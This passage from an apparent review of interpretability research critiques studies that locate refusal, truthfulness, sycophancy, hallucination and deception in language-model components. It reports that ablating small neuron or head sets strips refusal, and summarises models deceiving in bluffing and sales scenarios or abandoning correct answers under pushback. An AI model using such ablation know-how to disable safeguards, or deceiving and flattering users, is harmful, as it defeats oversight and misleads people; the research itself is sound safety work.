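| Medical | 10% | 0.77 | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.56 | 0.005 | 0.56 |

This is good evidence of specificity for the first three categories, but weaker evidence for the medical and legal ones, where even zeroing LRP's rows reduced mathematics accuracy to about zero. The random selection had no penalty protecting ordinary text, and in two smaller Llama models, zeroing a random 10 percent of rows raised perplexity above 7,000. A model in that state may be unable to write a refusal or anything else. A fairer control would use random rows that are as important for ordinary text as LRP's rows.

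The differences from random zeroing also overstate how much refusal the edit added. On hate requests, random zeroing lowered refusal from 0.49 to 0.27, so editing LRP's rows raised refusal by 0.54 relative to random zeroing but only 0.33 relative to the unedited model. The control covers only LRP in one model, so it doesn't test the specificity of the rows selected by integrated gradients.

### Why nearly disjoint edits can both work

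Eswar and colleagues infer that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace" because the top rows picked by LRP and integrated gradients overlap by only 3 to 6 percent. But many sets of compliance-promoting rows would work if the rows' effects simply added up.

Suppose that on some harmful request the signals for refusal add up to 3, while twenty rows each add 0.2 to compliance, for a total of 4, so the model complies. Zeroing any six of those rows lowers compliance to 2.8, and the model refuses. The twenty rows contain three sets of six that don't overlap, so LRP might find one set and integrated gradients another. None of these edits changes the components that produce the 3, so the experiment would give the same result whether the model's own refusals came from a single neuron or half the network.

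Locating those components requires the opposite test, removing rows that support refusal and then testing the model on requests it previously refused. Eswar and colleagues don't run this test, and as a precaution they withhold any selections designed to remove refusal.

Counting rows may also exaggerate the disagreement. An MLP neuron in these models multiplies the outputs of two rows, so zeroing either row sets the neuron's output to zero. If LRP selected one row of each pair and integrated gradients selected the other, the overlap would be zero even though the edits had the same effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, 78 percent of LRP's top rows belong to such pairs. Counting shared neurons instead of shared rows would show how much of the disagreement comes from this. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because in that model LRP's top rows are most common in the last third of the layers, while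 integrated gradients' top rows are most common in the first third.

### One method on ten datasets

The two selectors gave different results on the same prompts, and a single method can also give different results when the prompts change. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this for four published methods of finding "safety regions", the parts of a model that supposedly govern its safety behavior. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests but did not compare the methods with each other.

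The overlap of the ten selections is the number of parts in all ten divided by the number in at least one. They also ran each method on ordinary instructions, removed whatever it selected there, and computed the overlap again. One of the four methods uses either SNIP or Wanda scores. Another, NLSR, works on LoRA matrices, which are small additions that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged.

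| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten selections | After removing general-purpose parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column of a matrix | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weight in a LoRA matrix | 0.39 and 0.45; 0.01 in Mistral | 0.08 and 0.09; 0.001 in Mistral |
| SafeLayer | Range of layers | No consistent range | – |

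Li and colleagues call most of these overlaps low to moderate, but a ten-way overlap can be low even when the selections share most of their weights. If each selection has 100 weights, of which 80 appear in all ten selections and 20 are unique to one, the union has 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 weights and the overlap is only 80/280, or 0.29. If the other weights instead recur in most selections, the same overlap could mean that only 31 percent of each selection is common to all ten. Overlaps between pairs of datasets could distinguish these cases, which the ten-way figure can't. Either way, selections of 1 percent of the weights would have almost no ten-way overlap by chance.

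The drop in overlap after removing general-purpose parts is more informative. In the same example, if ordinary instructions also select 40 of the 80 common weights, removing those 40 leaves 40 common weights out of 240, an overlap of 0.17. For SNIP in Llama-2-7B, one such removal lowered the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18. The most reproducible part of a "safety region" therefore seems to be a part the model also uses for ordinary requests.

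Wanda's high overlap is consistent with this. Wanda also failed in the audit by Eswar and colleagues despite having the most stable rankings of any selector, although they used a version that scores whole rows. High agreement across datasets is not evidence that Wanda finds safety weights better than SNIP does.

The source of the prompts mattered more than the particular sample. Nine of the ten datasets used for SafeNeuron came from one collection. In Llama-3-8B, the overlap fell by 3.3 percent when one of those nine was added last, and by 23.7 percent when the dataset from another source was added last. When each dataset covered a single type of harm, SNIP and Wanda also selected more similar weights for more similar topics, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77 across only five topics. SafeNeuron's correlations were 0.12 to 0.28.

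Li and colleagues require a true safety region to be the same for every kind of harmful request. That standard may be too strict, because a model could refuse requests about drugs and about cybercrime through partly different weights. Eswar and colleagues found such a pattern in Qwen3-8B. The rows LRP selected for hate and crime had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45, and those for medical and legal requests had an overlap of 0.29. Pairs with one category from each group had an overlap of at most 0.13. The first two figures are much higher than the overlap between LRP and integrated gradients on a single category, though the third may not be. If the selections were of similar size, changing the method altered them more than changing the type of harm did.

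Li and colleagues replicated only the first of SafeLayer's two stages. The first stage compares activations on harmful and harmless prompts layer by layer, and with all ten datasets these began to diverge in the middle layers. The second stage is an intervention that scales the weights in a range of layers to find the range that most affects refusals of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results for this stage, although they had to write their own evaluation because the original code wasn't available. Across three sets of questions, the effect in Llama 2 peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29.

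### Screening neurons with forward passes

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, rank MLP neurons without gradients. They run the model on a harmful request and on an altered version of it, and give each neuron the score

$$I_n=c_n\,(\tilde a_n-a_n).$$

Here $a_n$ and $\tilde a_n$ are the neuron's activations on the two versions, and $c_n$ measures how strongly its output weights directly favor refusal tokens over compliance tokens. The formula resembles attribution patching, except that $c_n$ leaves out effects through later layers.

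In Qwen3-4B, the 50 highest-ranked of 350,208 neurons were all in the last seven layers. Setting them to zero lowered the refusal metric by 64 percent on the 16 requests used to find them and by 57 percent on 200 new ones. Zeroing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent. Patching the 50 neurons' activations from harmful requests into six harmless ones made the model refuse all six. The set therefore passes tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity for this metric.

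Liu and colleagues also predicted the size of the effect by adding up the neurons' direct contributions. They predicted a change of −38.5 and measured −37.9. Close agreement is easier to get for neurons near the output, because few later layers can change in response. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured effects were 11 to 37 percent larger than predicted.

The replies show that the neurons mostly control how Qwen3-4B words a refusal. The ablation changed the type of reply for about 80 percent of 520 harmful requests, usually from a stock refusal to a warning that the act is illegal. Liu and colleagues classified only three replies as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. Yet they report that in a smaller test the same ablation turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. The two tests very likely used different definitions of compliance. In the smaller one, they examined only the first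 60 tokens of each reply and may have counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance.

They also ranked neurons by three gradient scores and ablated the top 50 from each ranking. The table shows how far the refusal metric fell.

| Model | Plain gradient | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Perturbation probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 32% | 30% | 30% | 29% |
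| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 45% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 47% | 63% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41% | 55% | 64% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21% | 40% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 42% | 43% | 30% |

Integrated gradients had the largest effect in four of the six models. These results don't fit Liu and colleagues' explanation that gradient methods find neurons that are important for any task. The gradient of a refusal metric is also specific to that metric. Selecting fewer neurons gave less reliable results. In Qwen3.5-2B, ablating the top ten neurons by plain gradient raised the refusal metric by 32 percent, so their net effect had been to reduce refusal.

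In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the neurons found by perturbation probing had no effect. Gemma rescales each MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the basic formula for $c_n$ does not include this rescaling. The null result could mean that no small set of neurons carries refusal in Gemma, or that such a set exists but was not ranked highly enough to be ablated.

The ranking was stable across random halves of the prompts. The top 50 lists from the two halves shared 47 neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.89. Altering the requests in a different way gave overlaps of 0.45 to 0.56, and using only requests about suicide gave 0.49. Measuring refusal by a different token lowered the overlap to 0.18, so the choice of metric can change the apparent location more than the choice of prompts does.

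Large weight changes during training don't reliably show where these neurons are. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after chat training and found that all changes above their threshold were in attention matrices. None of the 50 refusal neurons they identified were among the weights with these changes. The weight transplants in *Localizing Safety Alignment* pointed to MLP weights instead, but the two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues' comparison measured only the size of each change, not its effect.

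### Learning which parts to remove

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, learn which components to select instead of ranking them. They give every component an on-off switch and adjust the switches by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps the selected circuit small. They train two selections together: a small circuit that should refuse on its own, and a remainder that should keep the model's general abilities but no longer refuse.

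| Llama-3.1-8B | Heads | Neurons | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | all | all | 0.8% |
| Heads and neurons removed | 3.03% removed | 0.79% removed | 96.9% |
| Only heads removed | 8.89% removed | – | 60.2% |
| Only neurons removed | – | 0.32% removed | 96.1% |
| Small circuit alone | 0.32% kept | 1.38% kept | 0% |

Removing heads and neurons together lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test only from 69.7 to 64.2 percent, so general damage can't explain the loss of refusal. This is stronger evidence about the decision to refuse than a change in opening words. But training directly rewards the loss of refusal, so the result shows where refusal can be interrupted, which may not be where the model computes it. Yu and colleagues don't report results for a random removal of the same size or the overlap between repeated training runs.

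The removed neurons and the small circuit cannot be the same set, although the paper describes them as the same. The circuit contains 1.38 percent of the neurons and the removal took out only 0.79 percent, so at least 43 percent of the circuit's neurons remain in the model that no longer refuses. The removal therefore tests necessity for a different set of neurons from the one the small circuit tests for sufficiency.

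The sufficiency test is also weak. A network missing more than 98 percent of its neurons could produce no harmful replies because it produces nothing coherent, or because it refuses everything. Yu and colleagues checked for the second problem when they applied the method to implanted triggers, and found that the small circuit stayed inactive on prompts without the trigger. For refusal, they report the small circuit's results only on harmful requests.

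### Three explanations for low overlap

Low overlap between selections could mean that several mechanisms can each produce refusal, that there is one mechanism but the selection methods don't find it reliably, or that refusal isn't located in any compact region. These explanations predict different results for components that support refusal.

| Test | Several mechanisms | One mechanism, unreliable selectors | No compact region |
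|---|---|---|---|
| Remove two selections separately, then together | Little effect separately, large effect together | Most of the effect comes from the shared components | Effects grow gradually with the number removed |
| Remove only the components unique to one selection | Little effect until the other selection is gone | No more effect than matched random components | About the same effect per component as the shared ones |
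| Repeat with more prompts and corrected scores | Each method settles, possibly on different mechanisms | Methods converge | Small changes in scores keep reordering the selection |

Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement between LRP and integrated gradients. In Qwen3-8B, LRP's rows for hate and crime overlapped by 0.45 despite coming from different prompts, so LRP is fairly consistent in that model. A selector can still make the same error every time, however. More prompts wouldn't correct that error, but removing the components unique to each method would.

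The 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B are evidence against the third explanation when it comes to the wording of refusals. They are much weaker evidence about the decision to refuse, because the model still declined to help with almost every request. The learned removals in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a small set can also interrupt the decision, but they were not compared with a matched random control.

Backup neurons, like those found in vision-language models, favor the first explanation. Eswar and colleagues' edits barely overlapped, but they don't add to that evidence because they removed support for compliance. None of these four studies independently selected two sets of components that support refusal, then removed them first separately and then together.

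## Truthfulness, sycophancy and deception

Most papers on refusal use the word in the same sense, but papers on honesty study at least four different behaviors, and a component that matters for one may not matter for the others. For example, a model that has learned a common misconception gives a false answer without deceiving anyone, while a model that can answer correctly may switch to a wrong answer because a user objects.

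| Question | Typical contrast pair | Behavior metric | What else can change the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model distinguish true statements from false ones? | One sentence with a correct and an incorrect ending | Logit of "True" minus logit of "False", or log-probability of the correct ending minus that of a control | A general preference for "True" |
| Does it give true answers? | A true and a false answer to one question | Log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one, or the share of generated answers that are true | Missing knowledge, or refusal to commit to an answer |
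| Does it give way to a user who is wrong? | A case where it kept its answer and one where it gave way | Share of correct answers it reverses, or logit of agreeing minus logit of disagreeing | Stubbornness, which also protects wrong answers |
| Does it assert what it represents as false? | An honest and a deceptive continuation of the same text | Logit of the false answer minus logit of the correct one, or the probability of a deceptive sentence | Obedience to an instruction to lie, or a change of wording |

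Gradient methods need a metric that varies smoothly with the activations, such as a logit or log-probability. The share of answers a model reverses has no usable gradient because it is measured from whole generated replies. Researchers using gradients therefore have to substitute a probability, which may depend on different components.

The fourth question also requires evidence of what the model represents. Some researchers avoid this requirement by telling the model to lie. *Representations in Motion* (2026), for example, replaces each attention head's activation in an honest run with its average from lying runs. It then measures how much the difference between the "True" and "False" logits changes, relative to its value before the patch. A head with a large effect may carry out the instruction to lie but play no part when the model deceives without being told to.

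### Choosing heads by probe accuracy

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to decide where to steer a model toward true answers. They worked with LLaMA-7B, an early open model, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their method

1. trains a probe on each head's output at the end of a question and answer, to separate true answers from false ones;
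2. keeps the 48 heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out examples;
3. computes each head's direction from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones;
4. adds a multiple of that direction to the head's output at every step of generation.

A probe on the best single head was 83.3 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Steering with heads and directions computed from 5 percent of the questions raised the share of true answers from 31.6 to 49.1 percent. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the test, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers, rose only from 25.7 to 25.9 percent. A gradient study would have to use a metric like this one.

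A model that always replies "I have no comment" gives no false answers, so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Li and colleagues used this score to compare different directions and different ways of choosing where to intervene.

| Intervention | True × informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random directions | 31.2% |
| Each probe's own weights | 34.8% |
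| Difference of means, all heads | 35.4% |
| Difference of means, dimensions with the largest weights in one joint probe | 39.2% |
| Difference of means, heads with the most accurate probes | 42.3% |

The random directions are a good control for the choice of direction, but there is no equivalent control for the choice of heads, such as steering 48 random heads along their own differences of means, or steering 48 heads chosen by patching. The result shows that heads with accurate probes can be good places to steer, but not that LLaMA-7B normally relies on those heads to answer truthfully. Li and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the mechanism.

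### Later tests of the selected heads

Accurate probes don't always identify a good place to steer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) followed the same steps in a Llama model, using only four layers in the second half of the network. The best head probe reached 78.5 percent validation accuracy, but none of the 16 combinations of head count and steering strength produced a gain. The probes separated higher from lower labels on the study's own contrasts, so this is a failure of the selection rule, not specifically of truthfulness steering.

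Other researchers have added a causal step to the selection of heads. *COMPASS* (2026), which steers models toward correct reasoning, starts from the premise that many heads encode correctness but only a few change the generated answer when intervened on. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) ranks heads by probe accuracy, tests the top 48 for hallucination and the top 24 for sycophancy, and keeps only those whose removal reduces the behavior. This test filters out false positives, but it misses any head that has a large effect and low probe accuracy, because only the top-ranked heads are tested.

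Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found a similar gap for models that abandon correct answers. They could read the signal from the residual stream, MLP blocks and attention heads, but steering worked best in a small group of middle-layer heads. The directions they found had limited overlap with published "truthful" directions, which is a reason to treat the second and third questions in the table separately.

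### A head ranking checked by patching

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, checked a ranking of heads against exact patching. In the sycophancy prompts, a user states a belief about a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The belief is right in one version and wrong in the other. A second task asks the model whether a statement is true or false. Pandey scores each head by how much its average output differs between the two versions,

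$$w=\lVert W_O(\bar v^{+}-\bar v^{-})\rVert,$$

where $\bar v^{+}$ and $\bar v^{-}$ are the head's averages on the two versions and $W_O$ converts them into what the head adds to the residual stream.

Pandey describes this as a first-order attribution, but it contains no gradient, so it ignores whether the difference affects the answer.

Pandey also patched every head individually in three models. The table shows the correlation between the score and the patching effect, and the number of top-ranked heads the two tasks share.

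| Model | Correlation with patching | Shared heads, by score | Shared heads, by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.53–0.61 | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.41–0.47 | 11 of 19 | 11 of 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56–0.59 | 21 of 32 | 3 of 15 |

Pandey concludes that patching reproduces the finding that the same heads serve both tasks. This holds for the two smaller models. In Llama, the tasks share three heads, which is still about 14 times the number expected by chance (the paper's figure of 2.8 doesn't follow from its own formula), but most of the heads with the largest effects differ between the tasks. Part of the drop in overlap could come from the shorter list of heads.

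The score is also unsigned, so it doesn't distinguish heads that increase agreement from heads that reduce it, and the direction varied between models. Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false beliefs from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy on true-false statements went from 69 to 70 percent. Those heads evidently help the model resist the user. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points. Accuracy on the statements stayed at 50 percent, which is chance level, so it can't show whether the model's factual judgment survived.

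In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the shared heads passed a test of sufficiency but failed a test of necessity. Patching them in restored about 13 percent of the difference between the two versions, compared with at most 1 percent for random heads. Mean ablation had the opposite of the expected effect in both models. In Llama-3.3-70B the effect was −20.1 percent, compared with −3.4 percent for random heads. Pandey attributes the failure to redundancy. Redundancy alone would produce an effect near zero, so the reversal needs further explanation, such as later components that overcompensate.

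### Reading truth and steering with it

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) compares probes on how well they classify statements and how well they work as interventions. It tests 16 models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each, on three datasets covering city locations, medicine uses and word meanings, giving 48 settings. Each dataset contains true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned whether statements about invented things are true, so their correct label is "neither".

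To test a probe's direction, they stop a statement just before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shift the activation forward or backward along the direction. They record the change in log-probability, $\Delta$, for the correct ending ($c$) and for a random ending of the same length ($r$). The effect specific to truth is

$$\beta_3=(\Delta^{+}_{c}-\Delta^{+}_{r})-(\Delta^{-}_{c}-\Delta^{-}_{r}).$$

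Suppose the forward shift raises the correct ending by 0.6 and the random one by 0.2, and the backward shift lowers them by 0.5 and 0.1. Then $\beta_3$ = 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. Dividing $\beta_3$ by the standard deviation of the unexplained variation makes the settings comparable.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested four probes this way, including TTPD, which fits one direction for truth and another for whether the statement contains a negation. The support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, learns three classes from the last token. Their own probe, sAwMIL, also learns three classes but uses every token in the statement.

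| Probe | Reading the three classes | Transfer to other topics | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Moderate | Limited | 0.155 |
| TTPD | Moderate | Limited | 0.411 |
| Support vector machine | Good on the last token, worse on whole statements | Below sAwMIL | Between the two above |
| sAwMIL | Good on both | Best | 0.439 |

TTPD steered almost as well as sAwMIL, although it read and transferred much less well. The support vector machine read well but steered less than TTPD. Reading accuracy therefore predicts the steering effect poorly here. However, the reading test puts TTPD and the difference of means at a disadvantage, because both learn only from true and false statements and need an added rule to assign the "neither" label.

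The steering scores also need some caution because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take the absolute value of the effect in each setting. A direction therefore counts as a success even if it lowers the probability of the correct ending when it should raise it. For the same reason, noise alone would score above zero.

The difference of means had the weakest effect of the four probes here, whereas it worked best in LLaMA-7B. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected heads and scored whole answers, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation after a layer and scored the next words. Training on the last token of complete statements and intervening earlier may also weaken its effect, but TTPD was trained and applied the same way and steered well.

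### A direction for giving way under pushback

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied what happens when a model answers a trivia question correctly and the user objects. A flip means the model then commits to a wrong answer, and a hold means it keeps the right one. They tested eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 568 questions and four types of pushback: a plain objection, an appeal to authority, an expression of distress and an appeal to what other people think.

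They computed the direction as the average activation before flips minus the average before holds, comparing only cases with the same question. To validate it, they left out one question at a time and measured how well the direction separated that question's flips from its holds. Before collecting data, they set the passing AUROC at 0.70. All five models below 7 billion parameters failed, and all three larger ones passed.

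They then erased the direction at every layer in three models and tested them on new questions.

| Model | AUROC | Flips before erasure | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the margin by which a direction clears the threshold predicts whether erasing it changes behavior, but three cases are very little support for this. Of the two directions above 0.70, one had no detectable effect, so the results don't favor 0.70 over any other cutoff up to 0.778. The direction in Qwen2.5-14B passed at 0.720 and would have been a useful fourth case, but they didn't test erasing it because of their spending limit.

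The failing case is also uncertain. Its interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points, and the two Qwen results differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about the same size. Only the Llama result clearly differs from the Qwen2.5-7B result, and those two models come from different families. The software for the Llama ablation also produced repetition loops in 13 percent of replies, with and without the erasure.

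Erasing a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B would test specificity better than erasing a failing direction in another model. The erasure test also used only questions that the model first answered correctly, so it can't distinguish less sycophancy from a general reluctance to change answers. Testing whether erasure makes the model keep its wrong answers would help. Without erasure, Qwen2.5-7B corrects 19.4 percent of its initial errors after pushback. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) similarly notes that a direction's power to change behavior and its specificity to sycophancy are separate properties.

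Aamir and Bin Adil also scanned every attention head and didn't reproduce the strong head-level signal that Genadi and colleagues reported, though the two studies used different prompts and read different positions. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes on 57 percent of first-layer heads beat their own shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25 percent in the middle third of the network. Head probes can mislead here, because a first-layer head can encode the wording of the pushback but can hardly encode whether the model is about to give way. Each question received each type of pushback once, so the wording always differed between a case where the model gave way and one where it held its answer to the same question.

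The effect is about as large as some measurement errors. Running the model at either of two lower numerical precisions changed 10 to 12 percent of the labels for individual replies. The results also depend on what counts as giving way. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain objections made the model give way more often than emotional ones did when only flips counted, but less often when withdrawn answers and other replies without a clear answer counted too.

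### Hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a very small set of MLP neurons, which they called H-neurons, predicts and influences hallucination, meaning answers that the facts don't support. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model.

The researchers asked each question ten times and kept only those the model always or never answered correctly. They then trained a probe on all 348,160 neurons with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes most weights to exactly zero. The H-neurons are the few with nonzero weights. In Gemma, eight H-neurons predicted hallucination on biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.974. The AUROC was 0.811 on general trivia and 0.628 on questions people had typed into a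 search engine.

The same data could have produced quite different lists of neurons. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. Across the three datasets, 19 of Gemma's 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selection. Refitting the probe on resampled data gave selections with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.45 to 0.69. With an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the selected neurons stayed in the top ranks.

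The correlated neurons can therefore replace the selected ones in a probe. Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether they can also do so in an intervention, where the result could differ because two neurons with similar activity can write different vectors to the residual stream.

Their own intervention gives only weak evidence that the selected neurons matter.

| Neurons suppressed | Gemma, trivia | MedGemma, biomedical |
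|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% correct | 48.6% correct |
| Selected | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Random, same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues report that suppressing the selected neurons has significant effects beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares it with no suppression rather than with suppressing random neurons. In Gemma, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by more than half as much as suppressing the selected ones. In MedGemma, it changed accuracy by more than suppressing the selected ones did, and in the opposite direction. Doubling the selected neurons' activity also lowered accuracy in both models, but if these neurons caused hallucination, suppressing and strengthening them should have opposite effects. The selected sets may include both neurons that promote false answers and neurons that prevent them, because the probe keeps both positive and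 negative weights.

*Truth Neurons* (2025) uses gradients to study the same target. It selects neurons with integrated gradients on TruthfulQA, suppresses them, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from suppressing random neurons. According to the paper, a loose selection threshold brings in neurons whose suppression impairs instruction following, which would look like a loss of truthfulness.

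### The sentence where deception becomes fixed

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, researchers can study at what point a deceptive answer becomes likely. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built five situations that reward deception without asking for it: a bluffing card game, directions through a maze, investment advice, a used-car sale and a salary negotiation. The rules of each situation determine whether an action is deceptive. In the card game, announcing a rank that doesn't match the cards played is deceptive. An action can also count as deceptive without being a lie, such as recommending a bad investment with a high commission.

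To find the decisive sentence, they keep the reasoning up to sentence $k$, let the model continue from there 50 times, and compute the share of continuations that end in deception, $\hat p(k)$. The deceptive commitment is a sentence where

$$\hat p(k)-\hat p(k-1)>0.3.$$

If 12 of 50 continuations sampled before a sentence are deceptive and 41 of 50 sampled after it are, the rate jumps from 0.24 to 0.82 and the sentence qualifies. Testing every sentence would take too many runs, so the search first finds roughly where the rate passes 0.5, then narrows the range to find the largest jump.

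The share of deceptive reasoning texts with such a sentence ranged from 16 percent in GPT-OSS-20B to 58 percent in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share was below half in three of the four models, so deception often had no single point of commitment by this definition. When there was one, it came on average 57 to 67 percent of the way through the reasoning.

Merrill and Srivastava then looked for the heads responsible for these sentences. They paired each deceptive sentence with an honest continuation from the same starting point, and used attribution patching to estimate how much each head's activation from the honest continuation would lower the deceptive sentence's probability. They patched the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and more heads together on validation examples from the card game, and kept the smallest set that at least halved the geometric mean probability per token. The table shows the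 reduction on new card-game examples, and its last column shows the result for the other situations.

| Model | Heads | Honest activations | Unrelated deceptive activations | Random heads | Honest activations, other situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 32 | 57.6% | 32.5% | 10.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-14B | 64 | 53.2% | 34.3% | 13.6% | 48.2% |
| Llama-8B | 8 | 45.5% | 34.2% | 2.5% | 30.7% |
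| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 | 75.4% | 67.1% | 27.9% | 77.3% |

The selected heads clearly matter more for these sentences than random heads, including in situations not used to select them. It is much less clear that they encode a choice between honesty and deception. Activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated texts contain no honest information, yet patching them into the same heads produced 56 to 89 percent of the reduction in the card game. Much of the effect seems to come from replacing activations specific to the original sentence. Patching from a different deceptive sentence with the same starting point would be a stricter control, because it would match the context and differ mainly in wording.

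A lower probability for one sentence also doesn't mean less deception, because the model could deceive using different words. Merrill and Srivastava tested behavior directly in Qwen-7B by steering the selected heads toward their honest averages for the first 50 tokens after the starting point. The share of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0 to 51.9 percent. This is better evidence about deception than the patching result, but the effect is considerably smaller.

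Merrill and Srivastava patched the heads only in groups, so their study can't show how well the gradient ranking matches each head's individual effect. The set of heads in GPT-OSS-20B may be large because many heads contribute, or because attribution patching ranked the important ones too low.

### Which methods share a task

Tiwari and colleagues' study of deceptive true-false answers, described earlier, is the only one of these studies to combine a probe, a gradient score and an intervention on the same components for one honesty task. But its gradient score is plain gradient magnitude, so it doesn't test attribution patching. Merrill and Srivastava also trained classifiers to predict commitment sentences, and the best reached an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.76. Those classifiers use final-layer activations and attention statistics summarized over many heads, so they don't produce a ranking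 of heads to compare with attribution patching.

Pandey states that attribution patching reproduces the head ranking for sycophancy in small models, but the appendix cited for this reports correlations only for exact patching. None of these studies ranks the same heads by probe accuracy, attribution patching and exact patching on an honesty metric. This comparison would take little extra computation, because Pandey has already patched all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 150 prompt pairs, which is the computationally intensive part.

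## Behavior installed by preference training and fine-tuning

Researchers can compare a model before and after fine-tuning by running both versions on the same text and patching activations from one into the other. This comparison isolates the effect of the whole training run, which may have changed many behaviors, rather than a single behavior as a contrast pair does.

### Patching between two models

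Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train preferences. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, the behavior metric is the margin

$$m=\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x),$$

and DPO adjusts the weights to minimize

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-m_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the margin of a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start of training the two margins are equal and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, raising the margin by 20 lowers the loss to 0.13. Only the margin counts, so training can succeed by making the rejected reply less likely, even if the chosen one becomes no more likely.

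Patching between models works like patching between prompts, except that the researcher saves an activation from the tuned model and inserts it into the base model's run on the same text. A normalized effect of 1 means the patch moved the base model's margin all the way to the tuned model's. The tokens always line up because both models receive the same text. But the patch also carries over everything else that training changed earlier in the network, such as the chat format.

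### A peak in the middle layers

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) applied this method to the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, using 80 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless models. Patching tuned activations into the base model raised the margin most at layer 8 (counting from 0) and had little effect at early and late layers. Chaudhury concludes that alignment passes through a bottleneck in the middle of the network.

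An L1-penalized regression also selected layer 8. It predicted the patching effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer, and only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient (−0.18). This is weak support, because the regression involves no intervention beyond the patching whose effect it predicts. The selection may also be partly arbitrary, as with the hallucination neurons, because distances at neighboring layers are probably correlated. The negative coefficient is awkward too, since it means a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain.

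Chaudhury then patched only the four largest principal components of the activations at layer 9. The margin rose by 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full patch, which Chaudhury takes as evidence that alignment occupies few dimensions. Chaudhury reports the variance these components retain as about 15 percent in one place and as a ratio of 0.986 in another. If the second figure is right, the four-component patch was nearly the same as the full patch.

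If the margin is computed from log-probabilities summed over tokens, general damage to the model could explain the result. A patch that makes every token less likely raises the margin whenever the rejected reply is longer. If each token loses 2 units of log-probability and the rejected reply is 80 tokens longer, the margin rises by 160 without any change in what the model prefers. If this were the cause, the random activations that Chaudhury patched in as a control would produce a similar rise.

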